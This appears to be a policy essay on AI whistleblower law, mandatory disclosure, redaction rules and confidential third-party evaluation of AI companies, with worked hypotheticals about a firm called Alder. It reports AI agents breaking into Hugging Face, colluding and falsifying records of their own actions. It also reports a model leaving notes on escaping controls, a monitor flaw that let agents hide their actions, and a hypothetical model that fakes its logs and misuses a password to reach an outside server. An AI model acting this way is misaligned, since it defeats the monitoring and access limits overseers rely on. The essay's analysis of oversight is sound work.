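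Sayidali and colleagues call Grassley's bill the strongest proposal so far, but argue that it doesn't deal with all the pressures that keep AI insiders quiet. The bill doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist or a safety group, even after a regulator has ignored the warning. Unlike the SEC's programme, it also offers no reward, and the right to sue for unvested shares later may not reassure someone who has millions of dollars in them.

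A company worried about spies could object that the bill is too broad because, unlike the trade-secret immunity, it doesn't require employees to report in confidence. An employee could send a training method to any member of Congress, and the Constitution would protect the member from a lawsuit for revealing it in debate. An employee who expected to be dismissed for copying files could also file a safety report first, and the company would then have to prove that the report wasn't the reason for the dismissal.

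The objection about confidence seems fair, and copying the wording from the trade-secret law would burden honest whistleblowers very little. The other objection is weaker because the bill protects the act of reporting. A company could still dismiss someone who sent the same files to a rival, and its access logs should usually be enough to prove the reason for the dismissal.

The bill also protects only a "lawful act", and it doesn't change trade-secret law. If an engineer describes a secret training method to a regulator to explain a danger, and no law has been broken, the trade-secret immunity may not apply. The company could then argue that her report was not lawful. Congress could settle this by extending the immunity to reports of danger.

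### One engineer, four listeners

Suppose an engineer in Alder's San Francisco office tests models for dangerous abilities. An unreleased model, which Alder's programmers already use, has broken into a replica of a hospital network and shut it down without human guidance. Her managers have told no one outside the company. They say they will reconsider the problem before release, but she thinks that is too late. The table shows whether the law would protect her if she spoke out, and how that would change if she worked in Europe.

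| Whom she tells | California | Britain | EU minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Yes, if she suspects a violation of law | Yes | Yes, under national rules on legal advice |
| A regulator | Yes, for a catastrophic risk or a violation of law | Yes, if a listed regulator covers the matter | Yes, for a breach of EU law |
| A journalist | No | Sometimes, for a very serious danger | Sometimes, if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent |
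| An outside safety group | No | Sometimes, as for a journalist | Unclear if the conversation is private |

She should probably start with her own lawyer, because Alder's lawyers work for Alder. If she suspects that Alder has broken the law, for instance by misdescribing the risk in public, she can tell her lawyer everything relevant, including trade secrets. If she only thinks the model is dangerous, she can describe the test result and leave out how Alder trained the model. Her lawyer can also tell her whether she is a covered employee under SB 53, which seems likely given her job.

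An employee can report a risk to the California attorney general or a federal authority if she has reasonable cause to believe that it is catastrophic. A test showing that a model could attack one hospital with 30 patients in intensive care might not be enough, but she has a much stronger case if 200 hospitals use the same software. She also needs to explain why the model might attack without human direction. If she instead fears that a spy will steal the model and use it to attack a hospital, LawAI's reading suggests that SB 53 may not protect her, though the federal bill would.

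An employee reporting a test to a regulator can give its date and say what the model did, who saw the result and what the managers decided. None of this would help a competitor build the model. She should describe the documents and say where they are, because copying them to a personal drive would make her look like the engineers companies have sued for theft.

No American law described here protects her if she gives a journalist the test result. Alder could dismiss her, sue her for breach of contract and ask a court to order her to stop. It might also claim that the result was a trade secret, though that would be harder to prove if a rival couldn't profit from knowing it. She can talk to the journalist about what is already public, and she and her colleagues can probably complain about their working hours.

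In Alder's London office she would have a better chance. She could go to the press if she reasonably believed the information was true, wasn't acting for personal gain, and the danger was exceptionally serious. A tribunal would also have to find it reasonable to tell that particular person, and would probably ask why she hadn't told anyone else first. In the EU she could go public if she had reported a breach to the authorities and they had taken no appropriate action, normally within three months. She wouldn't have to wait if she reasonably believed the breach might be an imminent danger to the public.

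**The outside safety group.** American law does not treat a safety group more favourably than a newspaper, even though the group may understand the danger and has no reason to publish the details. The trade-secret immunity covers a report that reaches an official "indirectly", so the employee might argue that a group which passed her warning to an official in confidence was only a messenger. Relying on that argument would be risky, and it would fail if the group used the information for its own research. If the group has a lawyer who agrees to advise her, she can talk to that lawyer instead.

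If Alder has hired the group to test its models and authorised her to work with it, however, she can tell it whatever Alder's arrangement allows. In September 2026 OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). President Trump called the commitments "morally binding", but a moral commitment gives an engineer nothing to enforce if her employer later decides that she told the evaluator too much.

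## What may a company withhold about its AI systems?

Alder's engineer would risk her job by telling a journalist about a test result that Alder may have no duty to publish. A private company can generally withhold anything the law doesn't require it to disclose. Until recently, hardly any laws required AI companies to disclose how they handled dangerous models, but California, New York and the European Union have now passed rules on this.

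A company owes different information to different audiences. It owes the public a general account of how it manages the worst risks, and a short report when it releases a model. It owes regulators early warning of serious incidents and, in Europe, technical documents if they ask. Customers mostly get what they can negotiate. A bank can insist on reading a security audit under an NDA before it buys access to a model, while a $20-a-month subscriber gets only the published documents.

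### California

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects some whistleblowers but is mainly about disclosure. Its heaviest duties fall on covered developers with over $500 million in annual revenue (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects unreleased weights from theft, and uses outside evaluators. When these companies release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results.

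A company may redact these documents where this is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and keep the full version for five years. Because a redaction must be necessary, a company should not be able to delete a whole page to hide one number. But no official has to approve a redaction, and readers can't see what was removed.

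Only the attorney general can sue over a breach, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in this group. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company can therefore sometimes withhold information about a danger, but it can't lawfully deny a danger it knows about.

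A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, but doesn't have to tell the public. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the state can be very short. It gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally.

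These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. From 1 January 2027 the office must write an annual summary of the incidents for the governor and the legislature, without naming companies or revealing trade secrets. SB 53 covers few companies, so voters may not learn much from a summary vague enough to hide which one had an incident.

Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) points out that SB 53 sets a high bar for reporting, so the state may not hear of many accidents either. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury resulting from the theft of a model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to bring out such deception. Nobody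 is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so OpenAI probably had to report the break-in only if the agents had deceived it in that way.

In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26*, which asked officials to consider extending the definition to recent loss-of-control incidents. A panel of experts helped them draw up recommendations, which were published on 18 November. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, these would cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours and make companies disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. The recommendations are not yet law, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December, when they return to Sacramento.

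Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's cautious start. They argue that AI changes so fast that early rules could lock in bad policy, while waiting could leave people exposed, and that SB 53 addresses this by making companies produce evidence that later laws can use. They also think the state must get enough information about serious incidents. The argument for starting cautiously depends on that, because a law meant to gather evidence fails if it misses most of those incidents.

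### New York and Congress

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and a version much closer to California's SB 53 on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), was introduced in January and copies California's redaction rule almost word for word.

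New York is stricter about incidents. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million each. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the system and can add reporting or publication duties by regulation. Large developers must also give the office the names of their major owners, including anyone with a stake of at least 5% if the company is privately held. The names could show officials whether a foreign government has bought into a company, which server security would not reveal.

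Congress has not overridden either law. President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws, but none of the administration's attempts to override them has been a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). As originally written, the FRONTIER Act, still pending in the House, would have barred states from imposing new requirements for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. According to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan's revision would let stricter state laws stand, expand incident reporting and require disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors.

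"Stricter" may be hard to apply. A state law could set a shorter deadline than the federal one but also allow more redaction, and somebody would have to decide whether it was more protective overall. People also disagree about how long any override should last. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to a proposed three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

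### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

Every provider must publish a summary of the data it trained the model on, using the Commission's template. A large company must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of text it took from them. It doesn't have to reveal how it filtered or combined the material, which is the part most likely to be a trade secret.

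The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand much more, including documents on a model's size, design, training methods, data and computing power. OpenAI refused to publish these details about GPT-4 in 2023. Companies that build a model into their own products are entitled to enough information to understand what it can and can't do, though the provider may still protect its trade secrets.

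The Act requires officials to keep the information they receive confidential, including trade secrets and source code. They may ask only for what is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers, and must delete it when they no longer need it. These rules matter for espionage because a spy who got into an office holding documents from every leading company could learn more than by breaking into any one company. California similarly compartmentalises reports on internal use, allowing only officials with a specific need to know to read them.

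A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, companies give the AI Office their safety framework and a risk report on each of their most capable models, without redactions unless national security law requires them. They publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce the risk, and may remove "sensitive commercial information" from them. That phrase is looser than "trade secrets" and could cover the memo about an ignored warning. Companies must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

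European fines can be far larger than American ones. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

### What an investigator can demand

These laws set out what companies must disclose without being asked, but investigators can use older powers to ask for more. After the Hugging Face break-in, Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive business practices. Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) orders OpenAI to hand over all its documents on the break-in, the safety measures it had used in the test, and everything about an unreleased model that was involved. OpenAI may black out material protected by legal privilege, such as advice from its lawyers, but the subpoena makes no such allowance for trade secrets.

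OpenAI could ask a court to narrow the subpoena or keep the documents sealed, and the public may never see them. One of the 16 requests is for the name of every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing. Some of them may have complained in confidence, for example through an internal hotline, and their names could end up in a state government's files.

### The White House Accord

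On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
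- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone else

The auditor's findings go to the board committee. The four layers don't require a company to show them to the public or a regulator, and the Accord creates no legal duty to carry out any of the layers. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard points out, though the companies agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

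An auditor with good access might still learn more than anyone could from a redacted public report, so the Accord could make companies safer. But if a company quietly dropped one of the layers, outsiders would probably find out only from a leak. California law might help a little, because SB 53 forbids false statements of the kind a company would make if it publicly claimed to have passed an outside audit of its catastrophic risks when it hadn't.

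### What companies choose to publish

The best measure of voluntary openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities. For the 2025 edition, they scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses the sources of its training data, how much computing it used and how it monitors misuse. They used information that companies submitted and searched public documents for the rest.

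The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Part of the fall may be because the researchers added harder questions about data and monitoring and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes image generators, scored 14. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask more questions about where a model's data came from, and it isn't competing to build the most capable model. Its score shows that a company can publish almost everything the index covers and stay in business, but OpenAI might lose more by doing so.

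Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. The case for trade secrecy is quite different for each. A rival could copy a well-chosen mix of data. The amount of computing power a company uses is a useful clue to its strategy, but knowing it doesn't help anyone train a better model. Figures on how many people rely on a chatbot for medical advice would be much more useful to doctors and regulators than to a competitor's marketing department.

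### Models that only the staff can use

A high score on the index wouldn't reveal much about a model the company hasn't released. Outsiders know least about internal deployment, which means using a model within the company's own operations, often before or without releasing it. Once a company sells a model, academics can test it, customers can complain about it and journalists can try to make it misbehave. Before that, only employees who have signed NDAs can notice a problem.

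Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and have a strong reason to use them for AI research. A model with a hidden fault could then pass it on to the next model, or weaken the checks meant to catch it. A company could also gain a great deal of power over everyone else before outsiders knew the model existed. Apollo recommended that companies tell governments how they use their most capable models internally, noting that governments already regulate dangerous pathogens and experimental aircraft long before anybody sells them.

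California's SB 53 requires companies to disclose some information about their internal use of AI. A company's published framework must cover extensive internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The company must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company in California may choose another reasonable schedule itself, but in New York the regulator must agree to it.

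The public never sees these summaries. A company must publish a release report, which would at least reveal that the model exists, only when it makes the model available to someone outside for ordinary use. It could use a model for a year to write its training code without publishing a report. In Europe, the AI Act's preamble excludes models used purely for internal processes, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect people's rights. It is unclear whether a model that writes code for the company's next model counts as essential.

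The Hugging Face break-in shows how much can happen before a release. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its models, including the unreleased one in Alabama's subpoena. Testing is narrower than putting a model to work, but outsiders had the same difficulty finding out about it. The subpoena cites a Reuters report whose sources said OpenAI took about a week to notice what its agent was doing. It also requests information about a model that reportedly "left notes apparently for future versions of itself", including instructions on escaping the company's controls.

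The public learned of the break-in partly because the victim, Hugging Face, published a detailed technical timeline. If the agents had broken into another part of OpenAI's network instead, OpenAI would have been the only company that knew, and SB 53 might not have required it to tell anyone.

### Alder's incident report

Suppose that Alder's programmers are using an unreleased model to write and run training code. On 3 March 2027 an engineer notices that the company's outgoing network traffic doesn't match the model's activity logs. The model has been falsifying its logs for nine days. It has also used a password from a shared file to copy some work to a rented server outside the company, apparently because Alder's own machines were busy. Nobody has been hurt.

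Alder's lawyers decide that this is a critical safety incident, because the model deceived the company outside a test and showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If they had decided that the risk was only slightly greater, Alder would have had nothing to report, and no official would have known to question their decision.

Alder must report the incident to California by 18 March, or by 5 March if the legislature has adopted the 48-hour deadline. If some of the programmers work in New York, Alder must also report it to that state by 6 March. In its report to California, Alder gives the date, states that a model in internal use altered its logs and moved files to an outside server, and explains why the incident qualifies. These four sentences are probably enough to comply, and the public is not told about the incident.

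In June, Alder releases the model and has to publish a summary of its risk assessment. The first draft describes the incident in seven statements. Alder's lawyers redact all seven, citing trade secrets.

| Redacted statement | Did the state see it in March? | Could a rival use it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model falsified its logs for nine days | Partly, without the nine days | No |
| An engineer noticed because the traffic didn't match the logs | No | Only to improve its own monitoring |
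| The model found the password in a shared file | No | No, but a hacker might |
| Alder had rewarded the model in training for finishing jobs quickly | No | Hardly, since other companies do this too |
| The exact formula and settings for that reward | No | Yes |
| The model writes about 70% of Alder's training code | No | A little, as a clue to how fast Alder is moving |
| Managers kept the model running for two days after the discovery | No | No |

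The state, which has a duty to protect Alder's secrets, saw only part of one statement. Under SB 53, the public gets a longer document with redactions, and the regulator gets a shorter one without them. It would make more sense for the regulator to get the full June draft too, since Alder has to keep it for five years anyway.

The reward formula is a real trade secret because a rival that had it could skip months of experiments, so Alder can justifiably redact it. But the formula won't be valuable for long, and Alder could probably publish it in the summer of 2028 and lose almost nothing. SB 53 doesn't make redactions expire, so Alder has no reason to remove the redaction then.

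Rewarding speed, as Alder did, is too common a practice to be secret. It may also be the most useful fact in the document for other scientists, because it suggests why the model started hiding what it was doing, and they could check whether their own models do the same. Alder can disclose that it rewarded speed without publishing the formula.

The statement about how the engineer noticed would only help a rival watch its own models more closely, which benefits everyone, including Alder. Alder's better argument is security, because a later model trained on internet text could read the explanation and learn to make its traffic match its logs. SB 53 allows redactions for cybersecurity, and Alder should cite that reason instead of calling the method a trade secret. The password is also a security matter, but only until Alder changes it, which it should have done long before June.

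The 70% figure is harder to judge. A competitor or an investor might use it to guess how quickly Alder will improve its next model. But a competitor can't copy a percentage, and a public worried about AI building AI has a strong interest in the number. Alder could write "most of our training code", which reveals less and still answers the main question.

The log-tampering lasted nine days, and managers kept the model running afterwards. Disclosing these facts would embarrass Alder but wouldn't help anyone build a model. Like the memo about an ignored warning, they probably aren't trade secrets, so redacting them would probably break SB 53. The attorney general could prove the violation only if she first suspected it.

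She would have a better chance if Alder described its redactions honestly. SB 53 requires the company to describe the character of what it removed, but labelling all seven redactions "commercially sensitive technical information" would hide whether each one covered a formula or a bad decision. If Alder had to label the last redaction "how long managers kept the model running", it would probably publish the sentence instead.

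## Can outsiders inspect a company without exposing its secrets?

Alder could describe its redactions vaguely because nobody outside the company would compare the published report with the full one. A third-party evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a company's models or examines its safety practices, could compare the two under a confidentiality agreement. It could then tell the public that most of the seven redactions hid nothing a rival could use, without revealing the redacted text.

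METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, has done something similar. In March 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). METR's staff read the unredacted report and commented on the redactions Anthropic planned for the public version. METR has also run pilot assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, so its agreements are a good guide to how confidential inspection works.

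### From contract to publication

An inspection starts with a contract that sets the questions, the dates and what the evaluator may publish. These agreements are mostly voluntary, so a company can negotiate for as long as it likes. On 5 October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, two people told Reuters, although both companies had publicly promised evaluators independence in September. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen a contract that could stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

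METR vets the people it hires by checking their backgrounds and references, then trains them with mock questioning by someone trying to get a secret out of them. The companies have discussed barring evaluators from working inside two laboratories at once. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. These precautions are sensible, but Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and could avoid one with a reputation for harsh reports.

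Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word. An evaluator who can only send questions to a finished model learns roughly what a customer could, while one who can also read its raw reasoning, search internal documents and interview staff may find out why the model behaves as it does.

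When the evaluator has written a draft, the company marks what it wants removed and may suggest other changes. A company that answers slowly can delay publication until a newer model has replaced the one in the report. In October METR proposed that developers commit to timely publication, private interviews with staff, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

Companies can use a right to redact very differently. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies then approved which non-public evidence METR could publish. METR said that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Six months later, Anthropic used a similar right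 and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### Anthropic's terms

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company laptops, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing the redacted material.

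Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may relax this requirement after the review. It is also developing a middle level of access, at which evaluators will see more and won't need approval to publish.

Excluding architecture is a serious limit because of the dispute over designs that hide a model's reasoning. METR's team can still look for hidden reasoning, for instance by testing how hard a problem a model can solve without writing anything. But if a new model proved harder to monitor, the team might not be able to tell whether its design or its training was responsible.

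METR's reports of November 2026 show how much a company can withhold even when an inspection works fairly well. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions, but not most of the evidence behind them. Their contract allowed them to disclose these restrictions, and they published a table of the important evidence they could and could not discuss.

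Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He also said the project had begun well before the October arrangement and was separate from it.

His argument is better than most arguments for secrecy, since explaining why research has accelerated comes close to telling competitors how to accelerate theirs. It is also convenient for Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Outsiders can't tell how much of the missing evidence would have helped a competitor.

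The redactions didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can learn about this disagreement without seeing any secrets.

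### OpenAI's terms

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied them on site, and the laptops OpenAI lent them never left the building.

METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's AI monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no independent right to disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has fixed every flaw that affected its safeguards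 in use, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

OpenAI had a good reason to keep the details private, since they could help an intruder avoid the monitor. METR and Redwood said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The restriction on disclosing redactions is much harder to defend, because disclosing that something was removed doesn't reveal what it was.

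OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it has made major redactions. The summer pilot didn't give them that right, so either the policy changed or the pilot was an exception. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators access similar to that of employees.

### The UK AI Security Institute

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's testing agreements with the UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as voluntary. The UK AISI isn't a regulator, so it can't make a company hand over a model. It said in 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary or security-sensitive information. It is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law applies to it, but that law has exemptions for information given in confidence and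 for commercial secrets.

The companies still benefit from these arrangements. The American centre had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and later found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in it. Its experts at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers, but then combined them with another attack, and the combination worked about half the time. Companies have more reason to welcome testers who find such flaws before criminals do than testers who conclude that a launch should be delayed.

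The British institute publishes some results that companies may dislike, including those from its December test, in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network. The table compares its terms with those of the others.

| Arrangement | Access | Main limits | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, from October 2026 | Internal systems and staff, for six people | No customer data, privileged information or architecture | METR decides, and may dispute Anthropic's narrow redactions |
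| Anthropic and SecureBio | One chapter of a risk report | A single subject | Anthropic must approve |
| OpenAI's monitoring pilot | Code, documents and some staff, for two people | Escorts, and devices that stay on site | Broad summary, with no independent right to disclose redactions |
| OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 records of agents' work, over six days | Seven questions, and no access to the main model | METR writes the report, and OpenAI may redact anything non-public |
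| UK AI Security Institute | Models and safeguards that companies agree to share | No power to compel access | Selected results, without proprietary information |

### What METR learned about the Hugging Face break-in

On 28 July 2026, METR published a list of questions that an independent investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day it agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions. Six closely resembled questions on METR's list, and one came from OpenAI. The agreement left out whether the break-in was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. Anyone judging whether such a break-in could happen again would most want to know these things.

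Three researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood, expected to spend two days at OpenAI. The company first gave them about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI had chosen these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the researchers couldn't know what the search had missed. After they pointed this out, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them a much larger set. The final analysis covered about 1,300 transcripts.

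The researchers then tested whether the larger set was complete. They picked 100 of the agents' messages to one another at random and searched the set for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that agents in the set had written well over 95% of the messages in the period, and that the set covered a little over 90% of the relevant activity. Other inspectors could copy this method, since a company that withheld transcripts would leave messages whose writers were missing from the set. It works only if the collection of messages is complete, and OpenAI had supplied that too.

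METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model. The investigation also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify records of their own actions and had sometimes succeeded on a small scale.

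The outside researchers could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI said it had shut down and closed even to its own researchers, so they could not test how it would behave in a different situation. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, but they could ask for more data, and the company often provided it. OpenAI confirmed that the transcripts were unredacted, and the outside researchers saw no sign of redaction.

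The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the researchers had AI agents do much of the analysis, running on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" about the attackers' reasoning. METR saw no case of the model lying but wasn't confident it would have noticed one. More time on site would have helped with this more than any change to the redaction rules.

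The dates OpenAI set also limited METR's review. The period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI's 38-page account covered the whole two months in less depth. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* fairly describes METR's work as an assessment of "model behavior", which is narrower than an investigation of the incident.

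OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's 91-page report. METR's private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30, citing intellectual property, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR said that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

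METR said it knew its conduct could discourage companies from inviting investigators after future incidents, and that this had affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the analysis, and it had recently raised commitments of around $71 million, according to METR's *Updates*. It could manage financially without OpenAI, but it couldn't do this work without access, which OpenAI was free to refuse.

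### Every inspector is a possible leak

Companies fear that evaluators will take what they learn to a rival. If each person who knows a method has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, as assumed earlier, then showing six inspectors a method that 40 employees know raises the chance of a leak that year from 33% to 37%. If only ten employees know it, the same six inspectors raise the chance from just under 10% to about 15%. A company therefore has a better argument for keeping inspectors away from its few most closely held methods than from ordinary incident records, which hundreds of staff may already have seen.

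An evaluator that works with several companies also becomes a target, because a thief who breaks into it might get secrets from all of them. In March 2026 attackers stole a digital key that METR used to reach public AI models. They used it for three weeks and consumed credits that would have been worth about $600,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. Two months later other attackers probed METR's public systems. METR (2026) believes neither group reached sensitive information.

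METR's precautions resemble those of the companies it examines. METR (2026) says it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers, and they refer to it by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when talking to someone who knows which company made it. Staff learn to keep secrets out of calendar event titles, which appear on the screens outside meeting rooms. They also learn not to confirm that METR lacks access to a model, since a spy could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

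These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but an evaluator that keeps every secret may be of little use to the public. Suppose a company commissions ten confidential inspections, three of them find serious faults, and it approves only the seven favourable reports for publication. The public will read only accurate reports and still be misled. The company may fix the faults, as OpenAI says it did after the monitoring pilot, but outsiders won't know if it doesn't.

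Inspectors also depend on staff who are willing to talk. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to speak to METR's team as they would to colleagues. OpenAI dismissed its technical contact for METR's work in October, so an engineer there might prefer to say as little as possible.

### Publication rights and regulators

The simplest remedy is a contract that gives the evaluator the right, by a fixed date, to publish its conclusions and disclose whether redactions affected them. This would do the company little harm, because a sentence such as "we think the model has crossed the warning threshold" doesn't help anyone train a model. The company could still remove technical evidence, but a 30-day deadline for marking redactions would prevent it from delaying a report by failing to answer.

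More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for independent evaluation, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The White House Accord does not settle such terms. Anthropic's terms with METR already come close to guaranteeing publication, though Anthropic could offer worse terms in the next negotiation. Publication rights also don't let readers check evidence they can't see.

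A regulator who received the unredacted report could check it on behalf of outsiders who can't see it. Europe's AI Office already gets nearly complete risk reports from companies that signed the code of practice. It could compare these reports with an evaluator's findings and demand an explanation for any discrepancies. To limit the risk from spies, it could keep the reports in one secure reading room, which is easier to defend than copies in dozens of inboxes.

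Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the supervision of large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. American regulators keep examiners permanently inside the biggest banks, where they can read confidential records and question managers. Bank supervision shows that outsiders can work among a company's secrets for decades without ruining it.

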